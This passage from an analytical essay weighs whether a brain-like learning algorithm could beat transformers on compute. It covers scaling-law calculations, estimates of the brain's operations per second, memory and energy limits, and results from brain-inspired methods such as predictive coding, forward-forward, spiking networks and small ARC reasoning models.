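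Knoche's next explanation is that the brain learns a model of the world and practises inside it, much as Dreamer 4 does. Byrnes objects that imagined experience should count too. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, learned from about 40 million games against itself. Even if it could learn the rules from 100 games and imagine the rest, he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person replaying a memory pays little attention to anything else, so mental replay mostly replaces new experience rather than adding to it. By this standard, a program that imagines 32 states for each real one has had 33 times as much experience as its count of real states indicates.

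Byrnes's point is a good one for comparing learning algorithms, but it is weaker if the brain can rehearse unconsciously and much faster than real time, as another commenter suggested. Byrnes finds that implausible but didn't explain why. For someone with one robot and a large datacenter, only real experience is scarce.

To account for the experience people have before they learn to drive, he also imagines a program that spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learns to drive from 30 hours of practice. He argues that this would be much easier than what self-driving companies do now, so someone would have built it if a known algorithm could manage it. Knoche replies that the resulting program might not fit in a car. He thinks there's a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person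 from about two years of varied driving. It would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. No one has tried this, so the disagreement remains open.

### Could the brain's size explain it?

Knoche's remaining explanation is the brain's size. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse counts as one weight, the brain is 15 times larger than the largest current model, which is rumoured to have about 10 trillion weights. Larger networks generally need less data, so a network as large as the brain might learn from as little data as a child does.

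The Chinchilla formula allows a test with D set to 130 million tokens and the number of weights growing without limit. The size term then vanishes, leaving only the data term above the floor. The table shows the results with the original constants and with those in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), in which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the original fit.

| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
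| Floor F | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.0 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.4 and 0.3658 |
| Size term at 150 trillion weights | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Data term at 130 million tokens | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Loss of an infinitely large network | 3.89 | 4.06 |

Either way, an infinitely large network that read only what a child hears would have a loss about 2.2 nats above an ideal model's. On a geometric average, it would give the correct next token about a ninth of the probability that the ideal model gives it. By the same formula, a developer could match that loss by training a model of 35 to 48 million weights on about a billion tokens, which would take an H100 roughly ten minutes. The brain's extra size hardly matters in this calculation, since going from 10 trillion weights to 150 trillion lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats.

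Patel makes the same argument more generally. In a model with the best balance of size and data, the size term and the data term of the loss are about equal, so removing the size term lets the data term roughly double without changing the loss. Because the data term falls slowly as data increases, doubling it corresponds to 7 to 9 times less data, depending on the fit. Patel rounds this to 10, but the human advantage he wants to explain is a factor of thousands to millions.

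So if the brain follows this formula, its size can't explain the gap, but there are several reasons to think the brain doesn't follow it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to networks of 70 million to 16 billion weights that read at least 5 billion tokens, nearly 40 times what a child hears. The formula also describes only one way of training. For an infinitely large network and 200 million tokens, the corrected fit gives a loss of 3.73, close to the 3.75 that Kim and colleagues measured with the standard recipe. Their better recipe has an estimated limit of 3.17, well below the formula's 3.73. Branwen makes this objection too, and thinks the training method he proposes might follow a more favourable law. That's still a conjecture, and a fivefold saving is far short of 100,000-fold.

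Next-token loss may also be the wrong measure for people. As Knoche points out, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token in 2022. A person could have a high loss and still understand physics or run a company. The formula shows that making today's models larger won't let them predict text well from the number of words a child encounters, but it can't be used to estimate how much data a different learner would need to think well.

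### Which efficiency makes up for a hardware penalty

A company that already has its training text pays for chip-hours. If a challenger needs 1,000 times less data but the same total number of operations, and has a hardware penalty of 100, its training takes 100 times as many chip-hours as the incumbent's. To break even, the factor by which it reduces data would have to be 100 times the factor by which it increases operations per example.

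A large enough saving in data could make up for running poorly on GPUs. Training a network of 150 trillion weights once on 130 million tokens would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation in the largest training runs of 2025. If the network were as capable as the models from those runs, this 1,000-fold saving would outweigh a 100-fold loss of efficiency on GPUs. But if it needed 1,000 times more computation per token, for replaying the token or generating possible continuations, the saving would disappear.

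The human word count is not enough to determine which of these is closer to the truth, because it doesn't measure how much computation the brain does on each experience. Knoche thinks that most ways of closing the gap require extra computation, and concludes that training a human-level system would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer GPU can supply. Byrnes agrees that sample efficiency is not the main support for his much lower estimate, which he bases on a guess at how much computation the brain performs.

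Sample efficiency can directly make up for a hardware penalty when real-world experience is the scarce input. Suppose the incumbent needs 100,000 hours of practice on real robots and one day of training on GPUs. A challenger needs only 1,000 hours of practice, but its hardware penalty stretches training to 100 days. With ten robots working around the clock, the incumbent is ready after 418 days and the challenger after 104. With 1,000 robots, the incumbent needs only 5 days, while the challenger still needs 100.

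The advantage of learning from less data therefore depends on how hard it is to get more. Hafner and colleagues point out that letting a half-trained robot practise in the real world is often slow and unsafe. Medical trials are an even clearer case, since there may only ever be a few hundred patients with a certain disease. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up, works on AI that needs far less data. For common office tasks, though, developers can pay experts to produce thousands of examples. As Patel notes, they then spread the cost over billions of uses, so they can afford to be very wasteful with data.

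When data is scarce, the incumbent's developers can also use more computation to reduce the data they need, and their operations run at full speed on GPUs. A challenger has to beat the incumbent after those improvements. Based on figures from Kim and colleagues, a challenger's 100-fold data saving would shrink to about 20-fold if the incumbent used repeated data, stronger weight decay and ensembles.

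## How many operations the brain needs to learn

Byrnes expects one gaming GPU to be enough to train a human-level system, because he thinks the brain performs fairly few operations. Researchers can't count those operations directly, but they can estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's work. Multiplying that speed by the length of an upbringing gives a rough figure for the compute a person needs to learn, which can be compared with the training compute of a language model.

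### Four ways to estimate the brain's speed

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) looked for a computing speed that would be enough to match the brain on any cognitive task, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He compares the problem to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by studying an old steel one. The study might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it wouldn't rule out a cleverer builder using fewer.

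He considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the signals that brain cells send one another.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that the retina's job takes 10^9 calculations per second, which he scaled up to 10^14 for the whole brain.
- The limit method divides the brain's power supply by the least energy that physics allows for an irreversible operation, such as erasing a bit. One calculation of this kind gives a ceiling of about 2 × 10^22 operations per second.
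- The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around internally. The research project AI Impacts used it to arrive at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith relies mainly on the mechanistic method, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to do the brain's work, and sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is required.

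### Counting spikes

Each spike that arrives at a synapse can push the receiving neuron's voltage slightly up or down. The cost of modelling this is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith puts the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15 and the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Several older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, but a 2003 study by Lennie calculated that an average of just 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

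The last factor is the hardest to pin down. One spike at one synapse could cost a single operation, which adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage. Real synapses are messier, because their effect builds up and fades over time, and one published estimate allows 40 operations for that alone. Carlsmith's high figure is 100, to leave room for whatever else might matter. The two ends of his range are then

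low: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

high: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, far fewer than its synapses, but the program may have to check each neuron many times a second, even when that neuron isn't firing. The number of operations this takes depends on how detailed the neuron model is.

| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
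|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in today's neural networks | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 13 every millisecond | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks electrical currents through the cell's membrane | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
| Deep network trained to imitate a detailed neuron | 10 million every millisecond | 10^21 |

The last row comes from a 2020 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor, a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith takes this as some, but not strong, evidence for a much higher figure, because a more thorough search might find a smaller network and the brain's work may not depend on the exact timing of every spike.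 His best guess is that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model includes more detail than necessary.

The complexity that Beniaguev's team found arises in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that dendrites might not add much computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up and applying one adjustment to the total takes about 1,010 operations. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches, each with its own adjustment, the total is 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more of them than there are inputs, so the number of operations rises at most about elevenfold. But this limit assumes that the program processes every input at every step. If the program processes an input only when it spikes, but has to update hundreds of branches every millisecond, the branches could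 increase the number of operations 100-fold or more.

Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers learning as well as signalling, but he stresses how little neuroscientists know. They have had a wiring map of the 302-neuron roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

### From one second to twenty years

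Twenty years is 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. Multiplying that by the brain's estimated speed gives the number of operations it performs from birth to age twenty. The largest known training run in the records of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing trends, is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the ratio of Grok 4's total to the brain's.

| Estimate of the brain's speed | FLOP/s | FLOP in 20 years | Grok 4's training compute ÷ upbringing |
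|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low figure | 10^13 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 80,000 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 800 |
| Carlsmith's high figure | 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^25 | 8 |
| Level he thinks unlikely to be necessary | 10^21 | 6.3 × 10^29 | 0.0008 |

These ratios are not compute-equivalent gains, because a 20-year-old and Grok 4 have different abilities. Grok 4 can answer questions on more subjects than anyone could study in a lifetime, while the 20-year-old can learn to drive, or learn a new job over several months and remember it. The true gain is larger than the ratio if the person is more capable overall, because Grok 4's learning algorithm would need even more computation to catch up, and smaller if the model is more capable.

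Choosing the largest training run for the comparison also makes the brain look more efficient. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Grok 4 was not considered markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch's table of large models gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, which lowers the central ratio from 800 to about 240. With GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the ratio would be 33. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so comparing the brain with the latest record run increases its apparent advantage about fivefold each year.

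To match abilities more closely, a commenter on Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) compared GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with only the parts of the cortex that handle language. The commenter estimated that those areas perform 10^21 to 10^22 operations in about 30 years, while training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 30 to 300 times as many. This ratio still doesn't measure the true gain in efficiency, because adults use language for a great deal that GPT-3 couldn't do.

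### Byrnes's case for a gaming GPU

In the essay, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's calculation and lowers most of the numbers. He thinks 10^15 synapses is too many, partly because that figure assumes every neuron has as many connections as the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. He prefers the lower firing rate and a single operation per spike. He concludes that 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that cost far less than a datacenter GPU, can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

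In January 2023 he gave a 75 percent chance that one such card could run a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, assuming researchers had first spent a few years making the method more efficient.

Part of Byrnes's confidence comes from a further reduction by a factor of about 100, which he says he is stating without justification. He thinks carrying out the brain's learning method directly should take far fewer operations than simulating the neurons that carry it out. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it takes orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a programmer who wanted a perfect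 imitation struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine.

These examples show that a detailed simulation can use 100 or more times as many operations as necessary, but not how much of that waste remains in Byrnes's estimate. One operation per spike is already a drastic simplification of a synapse, much closer to the rough imitation of the console than to the perfect one. If the estimate were still 100 times too high, 100 spikes arriving at synapses would, on average, do only one operation's worth of useful work. Byrnes thinks this is possible, because one theory he finds plausible reduces much of what dendrites do to simple logic, such as checking whether two inputs arrive together.

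The extra factor of 100 matters a great deal for training but hardly at all for running a finished system, since the card can already do almost 10^14 operations per second. At 10^14 FLOP/s, an upbringing takes 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and one RTX 4090 at full speed would need 24 years. If training needs 100 times less compute, the card would need about three months. The claim that a gaming GPU could train a human-level system in a reasonable time therefore depends on this factor, which Byrnes defends less than his other numbers.

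He also points out that a brain needs little training compared with the work it does afterwards. Raising a child to be an engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has put the same ratio at several hundred million. One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that the brain is a very large network with too little time to learn. The Chinchilla formula implies that a network that size should train for millions of years. Byrnes doubts that this explains most of the difference, because he thinks the cortex learns too differently from a transformer for the formula to apply.

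### Would memory be the real limit?

Carlsmith assumes that a computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and he warns that his figures alone aren't enough to judge whether a particular machine would be good enough. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a whole brain, for example, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every time step.

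Byrnes originally argued that a person's knowledge would fit into about 10 gigabytes. He assumed a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in language models. GPT-3 could probably be compressed to 100 gigabytes, and he guessed it holds 100 times as much of this knowledge as a person does. That implies about 1 gigabyte for that tenth of the cortex and 10 for all of it. As a rough check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate 10 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 could read that much from memory 100 times a second.

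On these numbers, the brain stores only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes attributes this to synapses calculating as well as storing, so a piece of information that takes part in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses. For example, hundreds of thousands of small patches of the visual cortex probably each have to learn to detect edges separately, while an image network on a chip can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere in the image.

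The engineer Jacob Cannell disagrees. According to Byrnes, Cannell expects training to take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it needs, rather than the arithmetic. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he puts the brain's capacity at about 10 terabytes, which would fill 100 high-end GPUs with 100 gigabytes each. Training would take 1,000 of these GPUs if it needed ten times as much memory as storing the connections does, for example to record each connection's recent activity.

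Memory bandwidth is a separate problem. A commenter on Byrnes's essay assumes that each of the brain's 10^14 synaptic operations per second requires fetching about one byte, which comes to 100 terabytes per second. Supplying that would take about 100 RTX 4090s, 30 H100s, or five of Nvidia's current Rubin GPUs.

Compressing the brain's knowledge might not help because, in Byrnes's summary of Cannell's argument, more compact storage requires more computation. For instance, a compressed model of a three-dimensional scene may have to use every weight to work out the colour of a single point, whereas a larger, uncompressed table can look it up in a few steps. If Cannell is right, compressing 10 terabytes into 10 gigabytes would save memory but greatly increase the number of operations.

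Byrnes replies that GPT-3 is compact and doesn't seem to have this disadvantage. He estimates that one training step on a token takes GPT-3 about 3 × 10^11 operations. If the whole brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s and a tenth of the cortex spends 0.3 seconds on a thought, the thought takes 3 × 10^12 operations, ten times as many. By the commenter's figures, the two take about the same number. Neither Byrnes nor the commenter can say whether processing a token is comparable to having a thought. But if it is, the brain is no more efficient than GPT-3 at using what it has learned, and any advantage must come from how it learns.

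In June 2024 Byrnes corrected two parts of his memory estimate. After a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, he raised his limit from 10 to 100 gigabytes, which no longer fits in the 24 gigabytes of an RTX 4090. He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain stores with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to track a vast number of possible ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one.

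He kept his headline probabilities anyway. He guesses that updating these rejected ideas accounts for less than 1 percent of spikes arriving at synapses, and that a program could ignore the ideas the rest of the time. At one byte per spike, 1 percent of 10^14 spikes per second is one terabyte per second, just what the RTX 4090 can deliver. But the program would still have to store the rejected ideas. If they fill Cannell's 10 terabytes, they need about 400 times the card's memory.

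The size of the hardware penalty depends largely on this dispute. If Byrnes is right that one stored number can serve 1,000 calculations, a program may be able to fetch it once and reuse it, as the incumbent algorithm does with its weights. If Cannell is right, the program fetches about a byte for every operation, and the GPU spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

Even 1,000 GPUs would be a small cluster for a large AI company, so Cannell's objection counts against training in a basement but not against a challenger winning. Finishing a 20-year upbringing in three months would require running at 80 times human speed. By the commenter's bandwidth figure, that would take about 2,400 H100s, if the work can be split among that many chips.

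Cannell has also estimated how much computation GPUs would need to match about 32 years of human learning. He thinks the brain's 10^14 scattered operations per second are equivalent to perhaps 10^16 dense matrix operations per second, and he arrives at a total of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. These figures already account for how poorly GPUs suit the brain's kind of computation, so applying the hardware penalty to them would count it twice.

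In 2023, GPT-4's training compute fell within Cannell's estimated range for the brain, and he saw little room for a dramatically better algorithm. Grok 4 used 5 to 500 times as much compute as he estimated for the brain. His figures now imply that the brain's method would beat current algorithms even on GPUs, unless the newer models are more capable than people.

### What evolution contributed

All these estimates start at birth. Nervous systems had already been evolving for about half a billion years, and if some of that evolution amounted to learning, an upbringing is only the last stage of training. At Carlsmith's central figure, Grok 4's training compute equals about 800 upbringings, so a challenger that needed more than 800 lifetimes of learning to acquire what people are born with would lose its apparent saving in compute. The limit is 80,000 lifetimes at his low figure and eight at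 his high figure.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that evolution can't have contributed that much. He points to the small size of the genome, which Patel also stresses, and to how little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. He accepts that evolution tuned the settings of the brain's learning method and the layout of its network, but he expects that a small team of programmers could find good values by trial and error.

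The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could pass on, but not how much searching it took to find that information. A combination lock's code is only a few digits long, but finding it by guessing can take thousands of attempts. So the genome argument makes it likely that programmers could write the algorithm in a reasonable amount of code, but the algorithm could still be hard to discover.

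Cannell agrees with Byrnes that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, scaled up and trained for longer. Unlike Byrnes, he thinks it unlikely that a far better algorithm remains to be found. He argues that evolution kept finding similar solutions in many separate lineages, and that human researchers have since rediscovered them as neural networks.

When estimating training costs, it makes sense to count the search for a design separately, since developers pay for it once. The incumbent also required a search. According to Transformer, AI companies use a lot of computing power on experiments to find the best training recipes, and the 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 does not include the decades of research behind transformers. If we added evolution's work to the brain's side of the comparison, we would have to add that research to the other side. The cost of a training run should include only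 the learning that every new copy of the challenger would have to repeat.

### What 20 watts can tell us

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. People often cite this as proof that its algorithm must be extraordinarily efficient. But power depends on two things:

power = operations per second × energy per operation

The brain's power use of 20 watts is, on its own, consistent with both ends of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, which differ by a factor of 10,000. Twenty watts is enough for the low end if each operation uses 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and for the high end if each uses 0.0002 picojoules.

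The energy per operation depends mostly on the hardware, so the same program can use very different amounts of electricity on two different chips. Synapses save energy by storing information where they use it, while a GPU has to move data back and forth between its memory and its arithmetic units. Some of the brain's energy goes into carrying signals rather than calculating. Byrnes notes that the energy a nerve fibre uses to carry a spike is proportional to its length.

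The brain's energy use provides indirect evidence about how many operations it performs. Lennie's calculation of how many spikes the brain's energy supply can support is one of the main reasons Carlsmith's estimates of firing rates are low, and the limit method depends entirely on energy. Both put upper limits on the brain's operations, but they don't show that a program using the same learning method would need few operations on a GPU.

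A new algorithm also wouldn't have to match the brain's low power use. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes calculates that a computer using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost $2 an hour in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to about $350,000 over twenty years. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, roughly 100 times as much.

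## What brain-inspired algorithms have achieved so far

If the brain learns with as little computation as Carlsmith's central estimate suggests, an algorithm far more efficient than the incumbent should be possible. Researchers have built many algorithms that borrow features of the brain, such as its spikes or its way of changing connections. These algorithms haven't yet shown the large compute-equivalent gain that the argument depends on. How much that matters depends on what their designers were trying to achieve and how thoroughly anyone has tested them.

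### Learning without backpropagation

Neural networks today are usually trained with backpropagation. After the network processes an example, backpropagation passes the error back from the last layer to the first and calculates how much each weight contributed to it. Each layer has to keep its results in memory until the error arrives. In the brain, a connection seems to change according to what happens nearby, such as the timing of spikes in the two neurons it joins. Several research groups have therefore looked for learning rules that need only local information.

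In predictive coding, each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next. The mismatches add up to a quantity called the energy:

energy = ½ × sum over all layers of (activity − predicted activity)²

When the network only processes an input, every prediction is right and the energy is zero. To train it, the program nudges the output towards the correct answer. This creates a mismatch in the last layer, and the activity in the other layers shifts until the network settles into a new balance.

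Equilibrium propagation is a general recipe for learning from such nudges. In its most accurate version, the program nudges the output by a small amount β towards the correct answer, lets the network settle, then does the same in the opposite direction. For each weight it records s, the rate at which the energy changes with that weight:

gradient ≈ (s after nudge +β − s after nudge −β) ÷ 2β

The gradient tells the program which way to adjust the weight. As β gets smaller, it approaches the gradient that backpropagation would have calculated.

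In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) combined the two ideas by training a 10-layer network on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.2 percent of test images, compared with 12.2 percent when the same network learned by backpropagation. Earlier predictive coding networks had not gone beyond a collection of 100,000 small pictures. *μPC* (2025) reported networks more than 100 layers deep, but only on simple tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits.

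The ImageNet run took 18 days on one A100 GPU, while backpropagation took 36 hours. This twelvefold difference in chip-hours includes both the extra operations and any loss of speed on the GPU. The network took ten rounds of updates to settle after each nudge. A version with only one nudge per image finished in 10 days, with an error of 14.0 percent.

Faster settling would help, but it wouldn't give the method a large advantage on GPUs, because the method approximates the weight changes of backpropagation and so learns about as much from each photograph as backpropagation would. Equilibrium propagation is attractive mainly for analog devices, where the network would settle through the physical behavior of the circuit. Kerjan and colleagues say it's unclear whether predictive coding networks could run efficiently on such hardware.

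The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, departs further from backpropagation. Each layer receives real examples and fake ones, such as an image with the wrong label, and learns to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the fake ones. No error passes between layers.

*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) tested it on transformers of five sizes, along with a less extreme local rule in which every layer learns to predict the next token by itself. The table gives each model's perplexity. A perplexity of 28 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. The last column is an estimate from the 6ND formula and the perplexities of neighbouring model sizes.

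| Weights | Training tokens | Backpropagation | Each layer predicts | Forward-forward | Compute "each layer predicts" uses ÷ compute backpropagation needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 0.14 billion | 138 | 166 | 516 | – |
| 16 million | 0.32 billion | 68 | 84 | 313 | 1.6 |
| 30 million | 0.60 billion | 48 | 64 | 275 | 2.8 |
| 51 million | 1.02 billion | 39 | 54 | 256 | 4.4 |
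| 124 million | 2.48 billion | 28 | 42 | 258 | 9 |

The largest forward-forward model did worse than the smallest backpropagation model, despite using about 300 times as much computation. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore below 1/300. The gentler rule was close to backpropagation in the smallest models, but its gain fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 as the models grew.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons why forward-forward falls behind. All the layers learn at once, so each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers before it learn. Deeper layers also tend to respond in nearly the same way to different inputs, which leaves them little to learn from. In one experiment, the team varied how many layers errors could pass through in a 12-layer image network. Accuracy was 53 percent when every layer learned alone, 72 percent when errors could pass within blocks of four layers, and 79 percent when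 they could pass through the whole network. Ordinary backpropagation, which also uses a better training objective, reached 86 percent.

*Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) introduces a stronger version of forward-forward and compares it with a closely matched network trained by backpropagation. On artificial data, forward-forward improved relative to backpropagation as the number of categories grew. On real images it fell further behind, from 2.4 percentage points with 10 categories to 5.9 with 100. On an 8-gigabyte GPU, Chen's version used 7.9 gigabytes of memory and backpropagation with small batches used 4.2, although supporters of forward-forward often argue that it saves memory.

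Learning rules that keep more of backpropagation do better. In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) split a transformer into two or four modules and used ordinary backpropagation within each, but passed no error between modules. Each module learned by predicting the next token, using a copy of the final module's table for turning output into words. They trained models of up to 2 billion weights this way on 15 billion tokens, and believe theirs is the first local method to train a language model with a billion or more weights from scratch.

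With two modules, SOLO's 2-billion-weight model did about as well as a 1.3-billion-weight model trained by backpropagation. Their perplexities on Wikipedia text were 21.57 and 21.61, and their average scores on six other tests were 45.8 and 45.9 percent. Because the SOLO model was larger and SOLO needs 11 to 13 percent more operations per token at a given size, it used about 1.7 times as much computation for the same result, making it about 0.6 times as efficient as backpropagation.

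SOLO does have a practical advantage, because a module can free its memory without waiting for errors from later modules. When Yin and colleagues split a model across several GPUs in a pipeline, SOLO trained it up to 1.44 times as fast as backpropagation. But a transformer in which errors stop passing backward at one or three points is only slightly more brain-like than an ordinary one.

### Spiking networks

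Spiking networks imitate the brain's signals, but the largest ones learn much as ordinary networks do, through backpropagation. A spike is all or nothing, so a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on the output. Gradient descent then can't be used to determine which way to adjust the weight. The usual remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network sends real spikes while it processes an example, but when the program passes the error back, it treats each unit as if it responded smoothly.

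*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of brain-like and conventional networks, reports that QKFormer, a spiking transformer with 65 million weights, classifies 85.65 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Ordinary transformers of similarly modest size do about as well. This result doesn't show that spikes reduce the computation needed for training.

Networks that also imitate how synapses learn are much further behind. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection grows stronger if the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires after. According to the survey, a network of 6,400 neurons that used this rule recognized 95 percent of handwritten digits. The five-layer networks that Kerjan and colleagues trained by equilibrium propagation recognized 99.7 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the spiking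 network learned without labels, but the survey found no local spiking rule that had scaled nearly as well as backpropagation.

### Small networks that reason in loops

In June 2025, Guan Wang's team published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a brain-inspired model with a planning part, a working part and only 27 million weights. The team reported a score of 41 percent on ARC-AGI-1 after training on 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle in this test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid.

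ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, then tried the model on puzzles it keeps secret. *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of the results, reports a score of 32 percent, which was impressive for such a small model but below the best at the time. HRM scored 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reported that the brain-like design had little to do with the score. An ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well. *ARC-AGI and Small Models* puts the loss from removing the two-part structure at about 5 percentage points. Much more of the score came from an outer loop that feeds the network's answer back in to be improved, especially during training. The network learned little from one puzzle that helped with another. It mostly memorized solutions to the particular puzzles in the evaluation, whose worked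 examples were part of its training.

The Tiny Recursive Model, a related design, is a small network that runs repeatedly on its own intermediate results. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper on it won ARC Prize's $50,000 first-place paper award in 2025. An independent check, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), found that the model reaches most of its final accuracy at the first step. Running it on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and taking a majority vote raised its score by 10.75 percentage points over a single attempt.

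The Tiny Recursive Model also relies on a label that identifies each puzzle. When testers replaced the label with a blank or random one, the model solved no puzzles. It therefore has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can solve that puzzle, and a fair estimate of the compute it uses would include that training.

ARC Prize compared HRM with a small transformer on the same task and found that HRM's brain-like part made little difference. This is a much fairer comparison than setting HRM's 27 million weights against the billions in a language model, because the language model's training also taught it to write essays and computer programs.

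### Learning from as little text as a child

BabyLM is an annual contest to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Its two main tracks allow 10 million and 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the organizers want to encourage methods that need less data, and that these tracks mainly test grammar.

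*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the first round, in 2023, scored higher than Meta's Llama 2 on the contest's tests. Developers typically train language models like Llama 2 on trillions of words, so the winners achieved these scores with a tiny fraction of the data. But the tests leave out most of what Llama 2 learned from the rest of its text, such as facts and programming, so, as with InstructGPT, the gain may not carry over to other kinds of tests.

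The contest also had a track that allowed unlimited non-linguistic data in addition to the 100 million words. The winner of that track trained on one source of text at a time and shuffled the order of the sources on every pass, which is a new training schedule rather than a new learning algorithm. The word limit also doesn't restrict how much computation entrants can use.

Investors have put far more money into the same goal. Flapping Airplanes, founded by Ben and Asher Spector and Aidan Smith, raised $180 million in January 2026. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Closing that gap might mean replacing gradient descent. The Decoder also reports that Core Automation, a start-up with similar aims, was seeking up to $1 billion.

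The company's estimate probably restates how many more words models learn from than people do, and doesn't describe anything the company has built. NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes* describes the lab as still secretive about its research directions.

In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn explains why the investment firm Sequoia backed the company. He argues that AI developers are now short of data rather than computing power, and he favours research that may take 5 to 10 years to produce results. A company with that view could meet its own goals without reducing computation.

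### How much the failures count

None of these programs has shown a large compute-equivalent gain over a well-tuned transformer. The tests may have been too small to reveal one. Researchers who tested only small models would have badly underestimated the transformer too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared it with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one.

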